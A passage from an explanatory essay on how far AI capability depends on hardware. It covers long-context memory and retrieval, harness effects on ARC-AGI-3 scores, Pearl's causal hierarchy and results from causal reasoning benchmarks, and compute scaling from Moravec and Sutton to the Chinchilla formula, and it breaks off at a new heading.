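The price becomes visible when the model tries to look something up. Suppose it stored many pairs and now presents the key $k_j$, scaled to length one, to get $v_j$ back. The matrix returns

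$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The sum at the end is interference from everything else in memory. It is zero if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 such keys. Beyond that number, the stored items start to interfere with one another.

A better update rule can reduce the interference, but it can't remove the limit on how much the state can store. A state of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ different values. If there are more possible histories than that, two of them must leave the model in the same state, and from then on it will give the same answers after both. In the example, this limit alone would allow around 80 million tokens of random text, but interference becomes a problem long before that.

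Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, belongs to a related family called state-space models. It also keeps a fixed-size state, but lets each input control how quickly older content fades. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared Mamba and transformer models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did badly when they had to look up a number in a phone book placed in the context. Beyond a few hundred tokens their answers were wrong, though often with several digits in the right place, as would be expected from interference. Mamba-3, a 2026 version, roughly matches Mamba-2's language-modelling performance with half the state, so better rules can evidently use the space more efficiently.

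Most developers who use these designs now mix them with ordinary attention. In Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025), three of every four layers keep a fixed-size matrix as their memory, and the fourth uses full attention and can look up exact tokens. Before storing a new value under a key, the fixed-size layers subtract what the matrix already returns for that key, so new information replaces the old instead of adding to it. The mix cuts the key-value cache by up to 75 per cent and, at a million tokens, generates text about six times as fast as a comparable model with full attention. Moonshot trained both models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, and at 128,000 tokens of context the hybrid scored 84.3 on RULER, a test of long-context recall and tracking, against 81.3 for the full-attention model.

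MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had less success with linear attention. Its M1 model of 2025 used it in seven of every eight layers, but M2, released later that year, returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax's engineers said that hybrid models had appeared to match full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale were clearly weaker at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. They also found the supporting software immature. The two developers' results may be compatible, since M1 used full attention in half as large a share of its layers as Kimi Linear did, and Kimi Linear had only 3 billion parameters active per token. Still, savings measured on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

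Even where a hybrid works, its computation still grows quadratically with context length if one layer in four uses full attention. The last of a million tokens would take about 5 times as much computation in attention as in the weights, instead of the 20 times it would take with full attention in every layer.

### Retrieval

Much of what a person knows about a job sits in files, and the person looks it up when needed. Retrieval does the same for a model. Software cuts the documents into passages and uses a small model to turn each into a vector. When a question arrives, it turns the question into a vector too, finds the passages whose vectors are closest, and places only those in the context. If it selects 5,000 tokens out of a million, the example model needs about 2,000 times less compute to read them. (The comparison flatters retrieval when many users ask about the same documents, because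 a provider can compute their keys and values once and reuse them.)

Retrieval fails when the search misses a passage or when the answer depends on the whole text. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, found that models given the full text did better on average, by 7.6 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested a compromise in which the model first saw the retrieved passages and got the full text only if it declared the question unanswerable from them. This cut the cost for Gemini by 65 per cent with nearly the same accuracy. Most questions evidently didn't need the full text, and the model could often identify those that did.

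Retrieval also has a fixed-size problem. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al., 2025) proves that vectors of a given length can pick out only some of the possible combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues then wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what various people like, with questions such as who likes a certain thing. The best single-vector models put fewer than 20 per cent of the right documents in their top 100 results. Keyword search did far better, so the failure is partly due to the search method, and a model that can run several kinds of search should be less affected.

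### How well models use the context they accept

A model that can process a million tokens won't necessarily find the relevant ones. Part of the difficulty comes from softmax. One relevant token must score $\ln n$ higher than $n$ equally irrelevant ones to receive half the total attention weight. That margin is about 7 for a thousand tokens and about 14 for a million, so a margin learned on short texts may be too small for long ones.

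*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) found that models became much less accurate as texts got longer. It tested 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens, hiding a fact in a text and asking about it in words that didn't overlap with it. For example, a text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

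Current models do better on at least some tests. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), a news item reposted from another site, reports that in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.63 on the very-long-context part of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, against 73.62 overall. This is one model's result on one test, and not every new model has improved. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long contexts, though much stronger in other areas. It is unclear how reliably leading models reason over a full million tokens.

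### Summaries and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

When a conversation grows too long, software can also have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. Suppose the example model reads a million tokens but compacts whenever its context reaches 175,000. Its total attention compute falls by about 80 per cent and its cache never exceeds 57 GB, which would just fit on one TPU v7 alongside the weights. However, the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

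A September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much this kind of software can change a score. ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trying actions, so each game tests learning from a growing history. Scores are higher for players that finish more levels and take fewer actions relative to people playing for the first time.

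ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses, meaning the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every developer, and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of how much the model reasons before acting:

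| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

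The best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the better run was also cheaper. Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the combinations of game and effort solved in both harnesses, runs in the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

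This is good evidence that software can substitute for hardware when a model is *running*. With identical parameters, the adapter needed about half the tokens to solve the same games. On these games, that was worth roughly a doubling of the hardware in effective compute, if a token takes about the same compute in both harnesses. The cost of the whole run in the adapter also fell with each increase in reasoning effort, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

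But part of the gain came from removing a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so they had little practice at working without it. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined gain in score, so the benefit of compaction alone is unknown.

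François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings open to every customer, provided that developers report them and their cost, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models because it holds the surrounding software constant.

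By that comparison, the model itself improved greatly, from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, had instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. Good context management didn't make up for the weaker model. Sol scored 38.3 with OpenAI's context management, less than Astra scored without it, even though Sol was playing the public games, which seem to be easier. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from additional training compute. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that fits hardware and methods equally well.

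An older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100 when NVIDIA ran it inside a more elaborate agent system, with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It scored about 30 per cent in ARC Prize's own test. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure its system's contribution, because the reasoning setting and much else also differed. Anyone can also study the public games, whereas ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps semi-private. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that 30 per cent was the most Opus 5's parameters could support.

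None of this shows that software could replace hardware for longer and messier work. ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended. It declined to call Astra general AI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores of 97 per cent or more, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

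The games are also unusually easy to summarise. Astra recorded them in its own shorthand of a few symbols per object, writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and lost almost nothing that mattered. A year of office work is harder to summarise because nobody knows in advance which remark in a meeting will matter. A system for such work could store everything in files and search them, keep terabytes of cache, or learn from experience by changing its parameters, which is a different kind of training.

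## Whether causal reasoning is a matter of computation

A system that remembers everything it has observed may still be unable to predict what an action will do. For example, a model with a long enough context could hold all the hospital records in the first section, but those records don't show what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Judea Pearl, whose principle Mumuni and Mumuni rely on, sorted questions of this kind into three levels.

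### Pearl's three levels

An *association* question concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another. An *intervention* question concerns what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. A *counterfactual* question concerns how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. Pearl writes the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be 1 as $P(Y \mid X=1)$, and the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to 1 as $P(Y \mid do(X=1))$.

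Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example in which association and intervention lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension, which in this example only resistant people have. Resistant patients who take the drug always survive, and everyone else who takes it dies. In the records, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who didn't. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. At the counterfactual level, about nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken the drug, so the doctors were mostly right not to prescribe it to them.

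All these numbers come from one structural causal model. The model has a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and background factors, and it assigns a probability to every setting of those factors. For a question of association, an analyst runs the functions and counts the results. For an intervention, the analyst replaces the function for $X$ with a constant and runs the model again. For a counterfactual, the analyst first keeps only the background settings that fit what happened, then intervenes in the same way. Anyone with the complete model can therefore answer all three kinds of question by calculation, but in practice people rarely have it and must work from the data it produces.

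### Two worlds with the same data

The smallest example has two variables, $X$ and $Y$, and a hidden coin flip $U$. In World A, $X$ copies the coin and $Y$ copies $X$. In World B, both $X$ and $Y$ copy the coin.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | $X \leftarrow U,\; Y \leftarrow X$ | $X \leftarrow U,\; Y \leftarrow U$ |
| Observed data | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) |
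| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. Every observation has the same probability in both, so after a trillion observations the analyst should still think them equally likely. A larger model or a longer training run would not change this. Knowing that $X$ came before $Y$ would not help either, since that can be true in both worlds.

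A few experiments can show which world the analyst is in. If the analyst sets $X$ to 1 and $Y$ comes out 0, it must be World B. A result of $Y = 1$ is twice as likely in World A as in World B, so ten in a row make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favor of World A.

Similarly, experimental results don't always settle counterfactual questions, which are one level up. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Either would produce these results. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

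### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. In almost all such models, information from one level does not determine everything at the next level up. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. For any model in which variables depend on one another, a second model with a single hidden common cause can produce the same observations but different results under intervention. World A is an exception between intervention and counterfactuals, because experiments there show that $Y$ always equals $X$, which determines every counterfactual.

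The theorem matters to the argument for hardware because, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, no amount of computation or data is enough to reach a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy from a lower level alone. In this respect it differs from the many hierarchies in computer science that sort problems by the time or memory they need, where a faster machine can help.

But the theorem shows only that some higher-level questions can't be answered from lower-level data. Others may be answerable. It also assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the causal structure. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly deny that it is a general impossibility result, and much of their work is about what an analyst can infer after adding assumptions.

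The drug example shows how much one assumption can do. Suppose the records include hypertension, $Z$, and the analyst knows that doctors decide by hypertension and chance alone. The analyst can then compare patients with the same $Z$ and average over the whole population:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=1, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$
$$= 1 \times 0.2375 + 0.0164 \times 0.7625 = 0.25.$$

This answer is right, even though the records it was computed from seemed to recommend the drug. Other assumptions let us infer even more. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a result that if effects are linear, noise is not bell-shaped and there are no hidden common causes, observations alone reveal the whole causal structure. But it is hard to know when to make such an assumption. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test can verify any assumption strong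 enough to let us infer counterfactuals from experiments in general.

The missing information can be small compared with a model's training data. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures it for certain families of models with $n$ yes-or-no variables and finds a gap between observation and intervention that grows as $n^2$ bits. This growth rate is plausible because there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of variables, and each pair may or may not have a direct causal link. A thousand variables would need roughly a million bits, which is less than most photo files. Knowing the causal graph, the diagram of which variables directly affect which, closes this gap as long as every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring. Finding a source for the information is therefore a bigger obstacle than its quantity.

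### Learning about causes from text

The best defense of language models is that their training data are not purely observational, because people write down what they did and what happened next. In the two-world example, one reliable report that someone set $X$ to 1 and got $Y = 0$ would be more informative than a trillion observations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the report describes an intervention.

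Some researchers doubt that models learn anything from such text beyond facts to repeat. In "Causal Parrots" (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that language models repeat causal knowledge from their training text. Pearl took a stricter view, arguing that a system that only optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association, however sophisticated its objective.

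Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system could learn to experiment only by studying others' experiments. They generated causal systems of five variables, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the structure from the results, and then chose the action that would raise a target variable most. A transformer-based agent learned to imitate recordings of the expert without ever acting for itself.

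In every training episode, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the new link and used it nearly optimally. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, including two based on correlations. In a follow-up with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent correctly experimented only on those five, even though it had never seen that combination marked together. It still had to intervene during the test, because watching wasn't enough.

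Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a model trained only to predict text. It had to change objects and observe the results to find out which feature (color, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and failed without them. The parameters were the same each time, so the improvement required no extra training compute, though the model had to process a longer prompt.

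Explanations could even make up for completely ambiguous data. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by that feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl thought was missing.

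These systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed only a few possible experiments. The agents also had an expert to copy. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and they don't claim that confounding, the problem of hidden common causes, is solved. But their results refute the claim that passive training rules out learning to investigate causes. A model trained on text can learn how to run an experiment, but if nobody has investigated a causal question, the model or someone else still has to run the experiment.

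### What a capable agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, no agent can act well without any causal knowledge. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of a certain kind to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its success.

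A simple bet shows how the reconstruction works. Someone sets $X$ to 1, which makes $Y = 1$ with an unknown probability $p$, but with probability $r$ they also force $Y$ to 0. A perfect bettor who knows this bets on $Y = 1$ as long as $(1-r)p$ is above one half. If the bettor switches to betting on $Y = 0$ at $r = 2/7$, $p$ must be 0.7. In their proof, Richens and Everitt query the agent's decisions under many such mixtures of interventions and work out the parameters one by one from the points where the decision changes.

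The theorem allows for imperfect agents. When an agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must know what has changed and cope with all mixtures of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables. Its best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, but its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success. The theorem therefore covers a classifier labelling images but not a robot moving through a room. Even under these assumptions, it holds only for almost all environments, because in finely balanced cases a variable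 can have no effect on the average result. A real system that copes with only some changes may need only part of a causal model.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and other colleagues, extends the idea to agents whose actions do change the world. It considers an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals almost as reliably as possible, and shows how to use the agent's choices to estimate the probability of each outcome of each action in each situation. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable and its goals longer. The result assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a finite environment, that the environment's rules stay fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. It fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome, because such an agent can act optimally without learning where its actions lead. The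 recovered model also covers only the consequences of the agent's own actions, which is less than a full causal graph.

Together the theorems give good support to the premise that general AI needs causal knowledge, at least if it has to cope with unfamiliar conditions and long tasks. They also lend some support to Yann LeCun's case for world models, although they imply that a capable agent of any design would contain one. But they give no estimate of the computation required. An agent could get its causal knowledge from experiments, from text or from its designers.

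### Where computation does matter

Once the necessary information is available, using it can take a great deal of computation. One reason is the number of possible causal graphs. If $a_n$ is the number of graphs without loops on $n$ labelled variables, then

$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k} 2^{k(n-k)} a_{n-k}, \qquad a_0 = 1.$$

This gives 3 graphs for two variables, 25 for three, 543 for four and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. If scoring one graph takes 1,000 FLOP, checking all the graphs on ten variables would take one TPU v7 about three weeks at peak speed. An eleventh variable multiplies the number of graphs by about 7,600, so a thousand of these chips couldn't check all the graphs on eleven variables in the same time.

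A better method can handle many more variables. Every graph without loops has at least one variable that affects none of the others. A program can remove that variable, solve the smaller problem that remains, and store the answer for reuse. When a graph's score is the sum of one term for each variable and its direct causes, this method finds the best graph for $n$ variables in roughly $n2^n$ steps. For 20 variables, that is about 20 million steps, while checking every graph would mean going through about $10^{72}$ of them.

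Yet even a perfect search of observational data can leave more than one causal graph possible. A chain in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ has the same pattern of statistical independence as the reversed chain. Even with no hidden common causes, these patterns only sort the 543 acyclic causal graphs on four variables into 185 groups. Computation can find the right group, but choosing among the graphs in it takes an experiment or an assumption.

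Simulation has a similar limit. Suppose an engineer has a trustworthy model of a bridge and wants to know how often a design would fail. The error in a random simulation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the compute. Counterfactuals can take more compute because the runs have to match what actually happened. If the evidence consists of 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each with an even chance, only about one random run in a million will match them all. More compute or better sampling helps with both problems. But if the model leaves out metal fatigue, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error caused by that omission.

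Reinforcement learning gets around the lack of experimental data by having a system act and observe the results, which can take many trials. A standard test needs about 39,000 trials of each action to distinguish one that works 51 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent of the time. If a trillion-parameter model processes 100,000 tokens in each trial, the comparison takes about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which a thousand TPU v7 chips could do in about two hours at peak speed. This amount of compute is a small fraction of the $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the earlier training example, but a system has to learn about far more than one pair of actions.

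The case for hardware in causal reasoning is strongest when the thing under study runs on a computer, because chips can then run experiments as well as calculations. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program has performed an intervention, and a company with more chips can perform more of them. The same is true of games and of simulators that have already been checked against reality. More hardware does not shorten the months needed for a drug trial or a crop, but better reasoning can still reduce the number of real trials by choosing more informative ones.

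### How language models score on causal tests

The most widely used test of formal causal reasoning is CLadder (2023). Its yes-or-no questions are generated by a program, cover all three of Pearl's levels, and describe a causal graph and some probabilities in words. Early models did only slightly better than guessing. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do far better. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports accuracy of 92.0 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1 on a sample of 100 questions.

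Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison on 9,866 newly generated questions. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on superficial features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the first numbers in it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. If they also tested a model at a medium reasoning setting, that score comes after the slash.

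| System | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 / 91.7 | 62.2 / 88.9 | 50.7 / 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 / 94.7 | 70.1 / 94.0 | 56.9 / 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 / 93.5 | 72.2 / 93.4 | 73.1 / 69.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 |

Letting the same model reason before answering raised its overall score by 9 to 15 points. That is about as much as the 13 points gained without reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, over some three years of development. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 13 points came from larger models and how much from better training. Among open models, OLMo with 32 billion parameters scored 63.9 per cent and a 7-billion version scored 55.3. Training on CLadder questions had a much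 larger effect than size. After 16,000 of them, even a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 52 per cent to over 94.

The small models' quick improvement is also a reason to distrust the test. Clarke and colleagues argue that it is possible because CLadder contains shortcuts. In many questions about a treatment's average effect, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may well have learned such patterns in training. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without anyone asking for it.

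They then removed information that a formal solution needs. Deleting the graph and the background conditions lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, still left the models 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could matter more. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

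Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely using superficial patterns. They give strong evidence against treating a CLadder score as a measure of causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about what the models are doing. Many of the stories describe familiar situations, so a model could guess a missing graph or the likely direction of an effect from general knowledge. It might still calculate properly when it is given the numbers.

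The scores on individual kinds of question also fit the shortcut explanation poorly. Collider-bias questions concern two causes that look related only because someone selected cases by their shared effect. The answer can be predicted from the wording alone, and the random forest got every question right. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 58.6 per cent, so it had learned neither the shortcut nor the principle. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0 per cent with reasoning and 70.1 per cent without it. This appears to be a real gain from computation at the time of use, though a subtler shortcut could exist.

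It's much less clear that the ability carries over to other problems. On CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, about the same as the 50 expected from guessing. Reasoning made no difference. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1. If the result holds up, it is a serious failure on problems very similar to ones the models seem able to solve. But it is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and the researchers asked for one-word answers. Other testers should check the result before anyone relies on it heavily.

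Corr2Cause, another benchmark from 2023, had already shown a similar weakness. It asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Most models scored close to chance, and models trained on the task did badly when the variables were renamed or the questions reworded. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on causal problems and reports that the model also improved on four other benchmarks. But one of these was CLadder, and Clarke and colleagues object that the study didn't check whether the model had learned shortcuts.

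CLadder also leaves out much of what makes causal reasoning hard in practice. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes, its questions supply the causal graph and the data, so they don't test whether a model can tell when the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. In the two-world example, a model could do every calculation correctly and still go wrong by assuming it was in World A.

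Better evidence comes from tests in which a model has to find things out by acting, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have reached its near-perfect score on them by reciting causal facts from its training data. But the games are deterministic, and a player can test almost any idea immediately by making a move, which doctors and economists can rarely do.

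## What additional computation buys

The case for hardware depends on more computation making systems more capable. The oldest evidence that it does comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), in which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI improves at the rate its researchers get faster machines.

The history of AI research offers something close to a natural experiment on the effect of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but most AI researchers kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), because money was short and more groups were sharing it. Progress was disappointing. After 1990, the computing power of a typical AI project doubled every year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cross-country.

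Chess was the exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily. Their ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences the programs could explore grew ten-million-fold. If the additional search accounted for the whole gain, each tenfold increase added about 270 rating points, enough to win 83 per cent of the points against a previously equal opponent. But Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Chess may also suit computers better than translation or robotics does.

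Faster machines also changed which methods were worth using. Moravec gives the example of software that reads printed text. On 10-MIPS computers it relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS it could learn typefaces from examples. Irpan and *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) both note that faster hardware also lets researchers try more ideas.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS and expected home computers to match it before 2030. Google's TPU v7 already performs over 20 times as many operations per second, though a FLOP isn't quite equivalent to a general-purpose instruction. However, his estimate is for running a mind, and producing one can take far more computation. The trillion-parameter training run's $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would take one TPU v7 over 800 years at peak speed.

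### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew advice for researchers from the same history. He observed that researchers tend to treat the computation they have as fixed, so they improve a system by building in their own knowledge of the subject. This works for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it does better.

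Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programmers combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation researchers add.

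Sutton's advice is about choosing methods when computation is growing, and it doesn't imply that more computation is enough. Even his vision example keeps some human design, since the networks use convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in an image. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes Moravec and Sutton in support of scaling, but attributes past progress to compute, data and algorithmic efficiency together.

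Sutton's first example and Genewein and colleagues' objection that brute-force search fails even in chess can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and Deep Blue looked ahead 14 half-moves on average while examining 200 million positions a second. Checking every sequence of that length would require examining $35^{14} \approx 4 \times 10^{21}$ positions, which would take Deep Blue about 650,000 years.

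Deep Blue managed it by using alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that chess programs use. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. In the best case this leaves about $2 \times 35^7 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{11}$ positions, which Deep Blue could search in 11 minutes, fairly close to what a tournament allows. To get the same speedup from hardware alone, IBM would have needed a machine about 30 billion times as fast.

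Genewein and colleagues are therefore right that the search had to be clever. But alpha-beta pruning contains no knowledge of chess. It works for any game in which two opponents take turns, and it benefits from a faster machine, so it is also the kind of method Sutton recommends. Even with perfect pruning, though, a machine ten times as fast searches only 1.3 half-moves further ahead.

Learning made search even more selective. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares Deep Blue with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to judge positions. Training these networks took computation, but it reduced the computation needed during play. AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue, yet reached superhuman strength in Go, which has far more possible positions than chess.

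### The return to pretraining

For language models, the Chinchilla formula gives a numerical estimate of what more compute buys. A developer with a budget of $C$ FLOP chooses the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ that make $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ as small as possible while keeping $6ND = C$. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, makes no difference to the loss. That happens when

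$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Combining this with the budget gives $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both penalty terms then shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss, the part above the unavoidable $E$, follows

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the exponent is $0.34 \times 0.28 / 0.62 \approx 0.154$. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.154} \approx 0.70$, a cut of about 30 per cent. The developer achieves this by making the model 2.8 times as large and training it on 3.5 times as many tokens. The next tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute, and removing nine-tenths of it takes about 3 million times.

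At $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the best split of compute between model size and training data leaves a reducible loss of 0.118, and ten times the compute lowers it to 0.083. The total loss falls only 2 per cent, from 1.81 to 1.77, because most of it is irreducible. Starting from a millionth of that compute, a tenfold increase would have lowered the total by 11 per cent. The larger run would need about 135 trillion training tokens, and the loss would fall less if the developer couldn't find that many.

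### Why lower loss doesn't translate directly into capability

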